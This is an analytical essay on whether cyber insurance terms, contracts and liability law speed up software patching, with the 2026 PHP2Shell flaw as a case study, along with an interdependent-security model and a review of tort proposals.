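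The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies firms that meet a short list of requirements, including installing urgent updates within 14 days. The National Cyber Security Centre says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, a research body for insurers. But only about 50,000 of 5.5 million private businesses held certificates in 2025, and the firms that volunteer are probably much more careful than the rest. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an insurer imposed the 14-day rule on other firms.

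Marsh repeated its study in 2025 with answers from thousands of organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), it again found that companies that patched more often did better, and automated patching was an especially strong signal. Relying on CVSS scores alone was a weaker signal, which is another reason for insurers not to base deadlines on severity.

### Why insurers learn little from breaches

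Insurers could improve these estimates by recording how each attacker got in and whether a patch was available, but often nobody gives them this information. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a breach, a lawyer usually directs the investigation so that its findings will be protected by legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a later lawsuit. To preserve privilege, lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, and they refuse to share documents with the insurer.

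Outside IT contractors may also withhold what they know about an attack. Pain and Romanosky write that these contractors may fear incriminating themselves if their own work contributed to it. As a result, an insurer can pay for a breach without learning that a patch had been available for three months.

A policy could require the investigators to tell the insurer how the attacker got in, the CVE identifier of any known flaw the attacker used, and when the policyholder installed the patch. But if the policy raises the policyholder's share of the loss for late patching, this information could cost the policyholder hundreds of thousands of dollars. Raising the penalty therefore gives policyholders more reason to hide delays. The insurer could promise to use the information only for statistics, but it would then need other evidence to enforce the penalty.

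### Do insurers' terms change what clients do?

For a long time, insurers' prices gave clients little reason to improve their security. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined the policies, questionnaires and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for a company's size and industry, and only the more elaborate formulas took account of the company's security.

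A few years later, prices still depended little on security. In Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen summarised a study of one large broker's US data on policies sold from 2019 to 2022. Insurers relied on applicants' own assessments of their security when choosing whom to cover. Scores from outside scans seem to predict incidents better, but they had no meaningful influence on premiums, so a firm that improved its score by patching faster would have seen little change in its price. Insurers controlled their risk mainly by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies. Ning adds that many insurers may not have had access to the scores, and insurers have adopted scanning more widely since 2022.

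The study also found no sign, in security scores or incidents, that firms became careless once they had cover. The earlier model predicted that insured firms would wait much longer before patching, but it left out losses that insurance rarely covers in full, and these may make real firms more cautious. A score built from outside scans may also be too coarse to detect a two-week delay.

Survey results are much more positive. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 76% of companies said they had increased their security spending to apply for cover, and in one by Delinea, 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both companies sell security products. The results suggest that insurers can get applicants to buy such products, but they don't show that anyone installed patches sooner, since a company can own a patching tool without using it.

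The software company Kaseya asked outside IT contractors what most drives their clients' security spending. According to *A Pen Test Is A Snapshot* (Hinton, 2026), 20% named compliance or insurance requirements, and the same share named a recent incident. These figures reflect contractors' views of their clients, and the first does not separate insurance from compliance.

Scholars who have studied cyber insurers are mostly sceptical that they make organisations safer. In 2018 Shauhin Talesh described insurers as "compliance managers" that guide clients through privacy law and security practice. But in 2021 Talesh and Bryan Cunningham concluded from about 60 interviews and an analysis of scanning data that insurers' new technology had a largely symbolic effect on clients' security. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore (2020) also doubted that insurers were governing security effectively, partly because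 of competition. Josephine Wolff's book *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) argues that insurers have done little to improve security, partly because they lack reliable data on what works.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that other scholars have greatly overstated how far insurers of any kind act as regulators. A cyber insurer that spends money to learn which patches matter cannot easily stop a rival from copying the result. An insurer that insists on tiresome precautions may lose the client before the precautions prevent a loss.

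Drawing on interviews with industry insiders about ransomware, Tom Baker and Anja Shortland argue in *Insurance and enterprise* (2023) that insurers exist to support business, not security for its own sake. Very strict requirements for getting cover would hold back both their clients and their own sales, so insurers do much of their work after an attack, by limiting the damage. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* reaches a similar result with a theoretical model in which, in most cases, an insured firm does less to prevent a breach and more to contain one.

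Much of this research predates 2021 and 2022, when insurers suddenly gained the power to refuse clients, so it may understate what they can do in a tight market. It also doesn't measure patching times, and no study published by late 2026 appears to compare how quickly firms repaired flaws before and after they bought cover, or under different policy terms. The nearest evidence is that US government agencies, which must follow CISA's deadlines, met them more often than organisations with no such duty.

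Insurers could run the test themselves. Coalition, for example, has more than 100,000 policyholders, so around 10,000 firms would receive an urgent alert in a year if the rate stayed at about 10%, as in 2024. It could offer a random half of them a lower retention for patching within three days and use its own scans to measure how long each group takes to patch. An insurer might prefer not to publish a good result that would help its rivals or a bad one that would embarrass it.

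### Falling prices and missing customers

Insurers can impose conditions most easily when cover is scarce. Ransomware losses grew quickly from 2019, and some companies found it nearly impossible to buy a policy. Marsh drew up a list of 12 controls, including patching and replacing unsupported software, and warned that a company lacking any of them risked being refused cover. In the last quarter of 2021, US cyber insurance prices were 130% higher than a year earlier, according to Marsh's price index.

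By the third quarter of 2025, the index showed prices worldwide falling by about 6% a year, and they were still falling in October 2026. In such a market, an insurer that demands faster patching risks losing clients to its rivals. Some gains from 2021 should last, because falling prices don't make firms remove protections they have already installed. Patching speed is more vulnerable because it depends on work that staff have to do every week.

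The share of companies in Marsh's data with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% between its 2023 and 2025 reports, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Yet in Verizon's data, repairs of KEV-listed flaws became slower and less complete in 2025. The two samples differ, and the number of flaws grew, but companies seem to have become much more likely to set targets and no faster at repairs. Nearly every company will now say yes if an insurer asks only whether a target exists.

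Insurers now want to know how quickly applicants find and patch flaws, according to a July *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Zafran's *Cyber Insurers Are Now Underwriting Your Vulnerability Response Speed* (2026). Zafran sells software for this work. The change is probably incomplete, because the risk analysts CyberCube were still urging insurers in November to make patching speed a core question, as Hinton's *An AI Model Caught 9 Of 10 Flaws* (2026) reported. Insurers also have gaps in their own patching, according to a study by the Insurance Information Institute and Fenix24, a recovery firm, reported in Risk & Insurance's *Insurers Face the Same Cyber Threats They Underwrite* (2026).

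Insurers' requirements affect only firms that have a policy. Pain and Romanosky estimate that about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, and the share is well below 10% among the smallest firms in North America and Europe. Worldwide premiums grew from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025, but higher prices in 2021 and 2022 account for much of the recent growth.

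In a government-backed study, 36% of smaller UK firms said the cost of insurance was prohibitive. In a separate survey, 31% of smaller UK firms said unclear or limited advice from brokers put them off. Almost half of UK brokers in another poll had met a client whose IT department said the company didn't need cover. The firms that go without insurance are often those that most need outside help with patching, because they have no security staff.

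Pain and Romanosky note that some companies buy insurance only because a customer's contract requires it. A customer that adds such a clause could ask for a policy that includes scanning and alerts. Otherwise the supplier has an incentive to buy the cheapest policy that satisfies the clause, which would let the customer recover money after an attack but wouldn't speed up security fixes.

### Scanning and alerts

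Some insurers reply that their critics are describing an outdated product. In *After Mythos: What Actually Changes for Cyber Risk* (2026), Coalition argues that a yearly questionnaire shows how secure a client was on one day, while attackers may soon need only hours to exploit a new flaw. Its answer is to scan year-round and alert affected clients the same day. It expects insurers that do this to win the safer clients and leave the riskier ones to competitors that still rely on questionnaires.

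Coalition is describing its own business model, but its argument is sound within limits. Alerts depend less on the insurance market than conditions of cover do, because clients are unlikely to leave an insurer for warning them about an attack. But the insurer usually has to wait until renewal to raise the price for a client that is slow to respond.

The alerts seem to arrive early. Coalition reports that its urgent alerts came an average of 6.7 days before CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog, and 18 days before for one flaw. That average can include only flaws that CISA eventually listed. CISA had not yet listed the other flaws in Coalition's alerts from November 2025 to February 2026, which could be very early warnings or false alarms. An alert can also come before the KEV listing but after the first attack. The *Q1 Ransomware Report* from Corvus, another insurer, gives an older average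 of 15.5 days' notice before hackers start exploiting a flaw, but that figure is unlikely to hold now that attackers are much faster.

There is much less evidence about what clients do with the warning. In one survey in Pain and Romanosky's report, 32.5% of respondents did not know their policy included any free risk services. Some firms resist advice that would disrupt their work, and some worry that sharing information will raise their premium.

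Experiments suggest that unsolicited warnings increase patching, but only to a limited extent. In 2014 Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed operators of servers with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and the warned operators patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than others. In 2016 Frank Li and colleagues warned thousands of organisations about several other security problems. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's owner worked best, but most recipients took no action. Those that did act often fixed only part of the problem, and repeat messages did not help.

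An insurer's security alerts should work better than a stranger's. The insurer knows whom to contact and can phone them, and the client has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Clients can also take each alert more seriously because there are few of them. That advantage could disappear if insurers use cheap AI tools to send many more. In an October 2026 test that Hinton described, an AI model caught nine of ten flawed pieces of code but also flagged five of ten safe ones, at a total cost of less than a tenth of a cent. The security firm that ran the test sells a rival approach and called the test a small experiment. Still, a client that gets a false alarm every week will probably stop reading the alerts.

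Outside scans also miss most of the network. They can show that a company uses a particular tool but not what it uses it for. *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling* (Hinton, 2026) attributes this limit to CyberCube. Some insurers now ask for access to data from inside the client's systems, which would let them see forgotten servers that still need patching. Mosaic launched a product in September 2026 that offers small firms monitoring throughout the policy period. Clients may hesitate to share internal data because the insurer could later use it to dispute a claim. They would find it easier to accept a policy that promises not to use the data this way.

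### Have losses fallen?

If insurers' efforts were working well, their clients' claims should be falling, or at least rising more slowly than attacks on everyone else. The 2025 figures are mixed. They come from Coalition's report; Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, on the insurer At-Bay; Lerner (2026), *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025*, on Marsh's clients; and Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

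| Source of claims | Who is covered | How often clients claimed in 2025 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | More than 100,000 policyholders in five countries | Up 3%, to 1.54% | Down 19%, to $116,000 |
| At-Bay | More than 100,000 policy years, a total over several years | Up 7% | Record high of $221,000 |
| Marsh | The broker's clients in the US and Canada | Down 29%, then rising late in the year | Not given |
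| Chubb | Clients in Europe and the UK | Five-year low for mid-size and large firms, sharp rise for small ones | Rising |

Marsh credits part of its 29% fall to better controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Its own ratios give a rough idea of how much patching targets could have contributed. If a seven-day target for critical flaws reduced claims as much as the 1.57 ratio implies, the rise in adoption from 53% to 89% would have cut claims by about 16% over the whole period between the two studies. That is an upper estimate, because the ratio also reflects how well run the companies with targets were. It also assumes that the 2025 figure refers to the same seven-day target. Some of the 29% fall must have had other causes, which could include fewer attacks on Marsh's clients.

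Chubb's split between large and small firms suggests one possible cause. If large companies improve their defences, criminals may turn to smaller ones, shifting losses without reducing the total. A fall in one insurer's claims could then coincide with a rise in losses at uninsured firms, and those losses would not appear in any insurer's claims data.

In At-Bay's data, virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to the office from elsewhere, were the entry point in 73% of the ransomware cases where investigators identified one, up from 38% in 2023. One in three ransomware claims involved a device made by SonicWall. At-Bay also sells a monitoring service, so it benefits when clients worry about intruders. Attackers can enter a VPN with a stolen password as well as through an unpatched flaw, so faster patching would prevent only some of these cases. The concentration of attacks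 on VPNs still helps insurers, because a rule about one kind of device is far easier to enforce than a deadline for fixing every flaw.

The better-supported benefit of insurance is smaller losses after a break-in, which fits Baker and Shortland's account. Coalition's average loss fell although its clients claimed slightly more often, and Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* states that a record 86% of clients hit by ransomware refused to pay. At-Bay's average loss rose in the same year, so this benefit is not universal either. An insurer that limits damage well may also gain less from pressing its clients to patch, because each successful attack costs it less.

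## What private agreements cannot reach

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers had noticed bugs there in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2026 the security firm Calif built working exploits with help from AI.

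PHP runs inside cloud services, suppliers' products and insured firms' own servers, so the episode is a fair test of the agreements described so far. The table lists the events alongside the last day each kind of deadline would have allowed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline that ran out |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | First known attack attempt | |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes | |
| 22 October | | India's one-day guideline for critical flaws that outsiders can reach |
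| 23–24 October | Most of a campaign that breaks into 24 firewalls | A contract allowing three days from the patch (24 October) |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to the KEV catalog | |
| 29 October | | CISA's three days for federal agencies |
| 11 November | | The three-week insurance exclusion |
| 21 November | | The payment-card industry's one month |
| 5 December | | Chubb's 45-day grace period |

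No repair deadline could have prevented the attempt of 17 October, which Moses traced on Amazon's security blog to a request that reached Amazon's decoy servers. Only the Indian guideline would have called for action before the firewall campaign. Even under that guideline, the owner would normally have had to wait for the firewall's maker to supply a fix, because PHP was part of the firewall's own software.

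Many server owners also had no ready patch. Only about a third of identifiable PHP installations ran versions that the main fixes covered, according to Bitsight's data. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) also lists source-code fixes for three older versions, so more installations could be repaired, but someone has to build and install those fixes.

Many organisations protected themselves by disconnecting. Sellers (2026), in *NSA warns of critical website flaw*, reported that Wikipedia and European government sites went offline. Japanese banks did the same. Fear of attack and public warnings probably hurried people more than any contract did, since the first days passed before most contractual penalties could apply.

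### Losses and claims so far

The known damage was small at first. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October, and that Germany's cyber agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. A week later the security firm GreyNoise had counted six successful break-ins, and another firm, Dream, had found the 24 compromised firewalls and attributed them to a Chinese attacker. On 22 of them the attacker only planted a webshell, a hidden program that accepts commands later, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) described a breach at a European government body that exposed password data, with signs that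 the attacker had used AI agents.

Insurance claims had not arrived in large numbers by 4 November, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026). Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, expected them to arrive weeks after the break-ins. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of it requires an exploit tuned to that server's version and set-up. Others thought this obstacle would not last. The training company OffSec pointed out that researchers at the security firm Wiz had used AI to finish in a week what once took a top team months.

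A firm with a 45-day grace period could have trouble if it makes a claim long after the break-in. Suppose an attacker plants a webshell on 23 October, the second day of the grace period, the firm installs the patch on 30 November, and ransomware follows in January. The insurer first hears of an attack in January. The firm should keep its server logs from October, because they may be its only proof that the break-in happened within the grace period.

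### Where private rules work

Legal scholars call the rules that parties make for themselves private ordering. The parties usually know their own systems better than a legislator does, and they can change a clause without new legislation. Ronald Coase gave the idea its best-known foundation in 1960, arguing that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who holds the legal right at the start.

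Real bargaining takes time and money, so other scholars looked for places where private rules work anyway. Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study of New York diamond dealers found that they settled disputes through their trade club instead of the courts. Diamond exchanges around the world could display the photograph of a dealer who refused to pay. The system worked because dealers traded with each other repeatedly, knew who had not paid, and could ruin a cheat by refusing to trade with him.

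The payment-card industry comes closest to this in security. Card companies can make merchants patch critical flaws within a month because a merchant that cannot take cards loses sales. But the system also depends on US federal law, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. This leaves most fraud losses with banks and merchants and gives the banks a reason to write security rules.

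Most software buyers cannot see whether a supplier has installed a patch, and many victims of a breach have no contract with anyone responsible for it. As early as 1943, Friedrich Kessler warned that powerful companies could use standard contracts to make law for their customers. In software, contracts have produced repair deadlines, but also the disclaimers and liability caps that limit what suppliers pay for missing them.

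### Attacks that come before the patch

The PHP2Shell case shows why suppliers often keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready. The identifiers of the PHP flaws leaked at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, while Linux distributors were still packaging the fix. Five hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*. OffSeq's decoy servers received their first suspicious request about two hours after the video was published.

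Until a patch is available, the useful duties are to disconnect or restrict the system and look for intruders. PHP disclosed a third flaw on 23 October with no emergency fix. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reported that the project advised users to switch off one feature until the next routine release. A contract that requires only patches would not have required anyone to follow that advice.

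Patching also leaves earlier intruders in place. *An Intruder Spent At Least Nine Days Inside Backup Servers* (Hinton, 2026) describes an attack on three backup servers running AhsayCBS, a program for managing backups. The attackers got in between 8 and 11 October 2026, before the program's maker had released a fix. They planted several kinds of webshell and stayed at least nine days before anyone noticed. If the owner had installed the fix on the day it came out, it would have met any patching deadline, but the intruder would still have been on the servers.

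A contract can address this by requiring a search for intruders after every zero-day, as CISA does for the most dangerous flaws. The drawback is cost. A bank can copy a server's memory before restarting it, but a company with four employees will have to pay someone else to do it, and investigators will be busy during an event like PHP2Shell.

### Software that nobody has to fix

PHP's maintainers had no contractual duty to its users. One of them found a memory flaw in 2024, and the security team then drafted several repairs. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made servers easier to crash, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the decision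 process and a lack of resources.

A deadline might have forced a decision, but possibly a bad one, since each repair would have harmed somebody. No buyer could have imposed a deadline anyway. Buyers can instead make an intermediary responsible, such as the hosting company or the maker of a product that contains PHP, or buy support from a company that writes fixes for old versions. The buyer then has someone to hold to a deadline, but that company may still depend on the unpaid project for the repair.

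Paying the maintainers addresses the problem more directly. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned a two-month audit of PHP in 2024, although a limited budget restricted it to the most critical parts of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The memory flaw was discovered while a developer was fixing another problem the audit had found. The money therefore helped find one of the PHP2Shell flaws two years early, but it did not get it fixed.

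In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for a small security team from Alpha-Omega, a programme linked to the Linux Foundation. Reports generated with AI tools soon added to the team's work, and Barron (2026) explained in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that a second specialist was joining briefly to help with them. A week before the emergency, Daubois (2026) described in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* volunteers and contractors checking every report by hand.

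Supporters credit the Foundation's funding with having PHP ready, as in the PHP Architect podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*. That is fair for the last stage, when the project responded to the leak by releasing fixes for four versions one day earlier than planned. But the Foundation still has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, while proposed code changes have nearly doubled in a year, according to The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

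The shortage persists because each user gains so little from its own payment. Suppose 10,000 firms depend on a project and a $1 million fund would save them $2.5 million in total. Each $100 given would save the firms $250, but the donor's share would be only 2.5 cents. Insurers that together covered 40% of the firms' losses would break even, so they have more reason to pay than most users do.

Security disasters increase funding for a while. When the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed in 2014, OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained it, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then pledged several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects, and OpenSSL hired staff. Twelve years later, a programming language that runs most of the web had a similar shortage.

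### Buyers who cannot bargain

A small company that buys accounting software online must accept the vendor's terms or go without the software. Too few buyers seem to read such terms for competition to improve them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that if enough customers compare terms, sellers will compete for them and offer everyone the same decent contract. But when Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, they found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

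The argument is stronger for shared cloud services, where a bank that negotiates a three-day deadline for fixes also speeds them up for small customers who never asked for a deadline.

Even a large buyer has limited power over a dominant vendor, because the buyer cannot credibly threaten to leave. A 2025 inquiry by the UK's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider in a year. Such a customer has to rely on contractual penalties, and a dominant vendor has little reason to agree to large ones.

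Buyers have had some success when they act together. In 2019 the Dutch government, which bought Microsoft software for about 300,000 staff, negotiated stricter privacy terms, and Microsoft then offered new terms to its business customers worldwide. European privacy law helped the Dutch, whose review had found that Microsoft's data collection put them in breach of it. No comparable law set a deadline for patches.

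Universities in the United States share one security questionnaire, so a supplier answers it once and a small college can read the same answers as a large university. This saves work, but the questionnaire does not commit suppliers to fixing flaws by a set date.

In 2022 an American health industry council published model security clauses for hospitals that buy medical devices, which spares each hospital the cost of drafting its own. Manufacturers can still refuse them, and there seems to be no published count of how many have accepted. Europe's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad have spread far more widely because using them satisfies a legal requirement. A trade association that wants firms to adopt its patching clause could look for a similar incentive, such as an insurance discount for firms that use it.

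### Duties that fade and breaches nobody sees

A repair duty gets weaker as it passes from one supplier to the next. If each supplier has an 80% chance of imposing the same deadline on the next, the deadline has about a 41% chance of surviving four steps. PHP is often deep in the supply chain. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) quotes the risk analysts CyberCube, who explained that many products contain PHP without their owners knowing. CyberCube has linked more than 600 technologies to PHP.

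The buyer can instead hold its direct supplier responsible for every component. But a start-up that owes $2 million to each of 30 customers is probably bankrupt, so the buyer should still find out which components it depends on.

The buyer must also be able to tell whether the supplier has done the work. The results of outside scans can depend heavily on a single flaw. Hinton reported that Black Kite found a KEV-listed flaw at 9.8% of the AI suppliers it scanned, but at only 5.5% when the Rapid Reset flaw was excluded. George Akerlof argued in his work on used cars that buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones will not pay extra for good ones, so sellers have less reason to supply them. Similarly, a vendor that patches in two days gets little reward if its customers cannot tell it from one that takes two months.

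Direct tests are more reliable. Coalition checks for PHP2Shell by crashing a server in a controlled way. A buyer that ran this test on a supplier without permission could disrupt the supplier's other customers and break computer-crime law. However, the contract can authorise the test and set a time for it.

### When one firm's safety depends on another's

Contracts can also fail because a careful firm remains exposed to careless ones. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal modelled this in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Their main example was airlines, where a bomb can arrive in a bag transferred from another airline that did not check it. The same model applies to two firms with connected networks.

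Each of two firms decides whether to pay c for protection. An unprotected firm has a chance p of a breach that starts in its own systems and a chance q of letting an intruder through to the other firm. q can exceed p because intruders may pass through the first firm without harming it. Protection stops only the breaches that start in a firm's own systems. A breach costs L, and a firm can suffer it only once.

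Take p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = $1 million. If the other firm is protected, going without protection costs pL, or $100,000 on average, so a firm protects itself when c is below $100,000. If the other firm is unprotected, the comparison changes:

- With protection, the firm pays c + qL, which is c + $200,000.
- Without protection, it pays pL + (1 − p)qL, which is $100,000 + $180,000 = $280,000.

The firm now protects itself only when c is below pL(1 − q), or $80,000. Protection is worth less because, in a fifth of cases, the neighbour's intruder would have caused the loss anyway. At a cost of $90,000, each firm's expected cost is:

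| | Other firm protects | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm protects** | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| **This firm does not** | $100,000 | $280,000 |

If both firms protect themselves, neither gains by stopping. But they can also get stuck without protection, even if neither is careless, because neither gains by starting alone. Each then pays $280,000 instead of $90,000.

A contract works well in this case. A penalty of just over $10,000 for going without protection makes protection the better choice whatever the other firm does. Binding one firm is enough, because the other then faces the $100,000 threshold and protects itself voluntarily. A large customer or an insurer that deals with both firms could start the change by threatening a fairly small penalty.

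If protection costs $150,000, neither firm buys it even when the other has, though each would face a cost of $150,000 instead of $280,000 if both bought it. The penalty must then rise above $70,000 to make a firm buy protection whatever the other does. Having more unprotected neighbours also weakens a firm's incentive to protect itself. A firm connected to five unprotected firms, each with the same q, would pay only about $33,000 for its own protection, and in practice it may have contracts with only one or two of them.

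The model fits firms that share a contractor or a network connection. It fits attacks by opportunistic criminals less well, because they may move on from a protected firm to an unprotected one. In that case, one firm's protection raises the risk to others and gives them more reason to protect themselves.

### Losses too large for insurers

Insurance works best when losses are unrelated. An insurer with 100,000 policyholders, each with a 1.5% chance of a $116,000 claim in a year, would expect about $174 million in annual claims. If the losses were unrelated, the total would rarely differ from that by more than a few per cent. But if one flaw hit 10% of policyholders, the insurer would owe $1.16 billion, nearly seven years of ordinary claims.

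The ratings agency AM Best said this fear had made insurers reluctant to expand, and Jones (2026), in *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*, reported that claims could run into the billions. PHP2Shell has so far been a slower threat. CyberCube expected losses to arrive gradually and shrink as firms install fixes, partly because an exploit for one version fails on another. These differences between versions protect insurers only while adapting an exploit to each version takes a lot of work. The firewall attacker had already built version-specific exploits, and Dream found traces of several AI tools in the attacker's files. If AI makes exploits easy to adapt, the insurer's 10% becomes more plausible.

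Insurers limit what they pay, which leaves victims to bear the rest of their losses. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a comparison by the risk firm Cyberwrite of 26 major incidents with data on almost 70,000 claims. Some of the small firms in Cyberwrite's cases closed for good. The 140-fold gap is an extreme because Cyberwrite chose well-documented disasters, and the firm also sells the models it recommends.

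Some other losses go uninsured because cyber policies usually exclude physical damage and property policies usually exclude cyberattacks, according to Hinton (2026), in *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says*. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controls in French supermarkets and heated fridges to about 50°C. The press counted 350 affected stores, while the finance minister put the number at 700. Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, said that many ran outdated software and others no longer received updates. Investigators have not said how the attackers got in. An insurer that does not pay for spoiled food has little reason to ask a supermarket about its fridges or press it to replace them.

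Insurers can pass some of the risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a large enough event occurs. In late 2023 they sold four cyber catastrophe bonds worth $415 million in total, but a single bad flaw could use up all of that money.

A government can promise to cover losses above a certain level. The US has done this for terrorism since 2002, which helped bring back terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001. The programme can include cyber policies, but only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism, and it had not certified any attack by 2025. An attack by an ordinary ransomware gang would probably not qualify. The Biden administration studied a separate backstop for catastrophic cyber losses but left office without creating one.

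Governments may still help firms that are attacked. After a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the carmaker support its suppliers. Help improvised during a crisis weakens incentives most, because firms can hope for it without having met any conditions. A government backstop agreed in advance could exclude insurers that do not check for KEV-listed flaws, or reduce payments for policyholders that ignored a warning. Such conditions have no track record yet for cyberattacks, and a government might find them hard to enforce against a large employer.

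### People outside the contract

Some flaws harm neither the buyer nor the seller. In 2016 attackers used Mirai, a network of hacked cameras and home routers, to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Many people had trouble reaching Twitter and Netflix. The cameras still worked, so their owners had no complaint and their makers lost no sales. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, argued that the market could not fix this because neither the buyers nor the sellers cared.

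The parties to a contract can let outsiders enforce it, but they seldom want to. They protect outsiders mainly when harm to outsiders also hurts the parties themselves. Data-breach laws create that link by making a company notify the people affected, who may then sue. A hospital therefore has a reason to demand prompt patches from the firm that stores its records. Someone who cannot use a government website for a day usually has no legal claim.

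## Liability rules that contracts cannot waive

Legislators can let people outside a contract sue a software maker, and they can stop makers from using contracts to remove their customers' claims. Consumer law already does some of this. In the podcast interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey pointed out that Massachusetts bars merchants from disclaiming implied warranties on consumer products, and that a 1975 federal law limits such disclaimers in some consumer sales. These rules give software customers little protection, because makers usually license software instead of selling it and courts disagree about whether it is a good or a service.

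A law that makes software companies liable for slow patches has to define "too slow". The proposals differ widely on this, as an invented case shows. A researcher reports a flaw to a software company on 1 March. Attackers start exploiting it in mid-May, and the company releases a patch on 15 June, 106 days after the report. The attackers break into a clinic on 20 May and a school on 10 June. On 1 August they break into a wholesaler that has not installed the patch.

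### What counts as a late patch

Lawyers have most often proposed ordinary negligence, which asks whether the maker took reasonable care. Scott (2008) set out the case for it in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*. One reason to give makers a duty to find and repair flaws is that they usually keep their source code to themselves, so only they can do it. Scott suggested that a reasonable maker would try to fix a flaw it knew about. Following industry custom would not always be a defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for lost barges because the tug had no radio for weather forecasts, although few tugs carried one. A maker could therefore be negligent for taking 106 days to fix a flaw even if its competitors took just as long.

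Under negligence law, the customer must also prove that the maker's carelessness caused the loss. A breach usually has several causes, including the flaw, the criminal and sometimes the customer's own failure to install a patch. Scott thought a customer would probably succeed if the court asked whether the flaw was a "substantial factor" in the breach, but might fail under a stricter test.

Jane Chong also argued for liability in a 2013 Lawfare series, *Bad Code*. One instalment, The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*, described how contract and tort claims had both failed software users, and mentioned a proposal by Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig for a new tort of "negligent enablement of cybercrime". According to Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), Chong later distinguished flaws a maker could not have foreseen from flaws already on public lists.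 Under that distinction, a late patch is one of the easier cases, because the maker has known about the flaw since 1 March.

A maker's liability may also depend on whether it knew about the attacks. In a 1970 case, a Washington landlord was liable for an assault on a tenant because it knew of earlier assaults in the building and had stopped employing a doorman. Musser points out that courts tie this kind of duty closely to the crimes a landlord could foresee. If judges treated software makers the same way, the duty to act quickly would be strongest from mid-May, when news of the attacks arrived. A KEV listing would be good evidence of that date.

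Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argue that the law of defective products would give software makers better incentives than negligence law, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023). A court would ask whether the maker could and should have chosen a safer design, given the risks it could have known about. Bambauer and Teplinsky write in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (2024) that neither hard work nor compliance with industry standards would necessarily excuse the maker.

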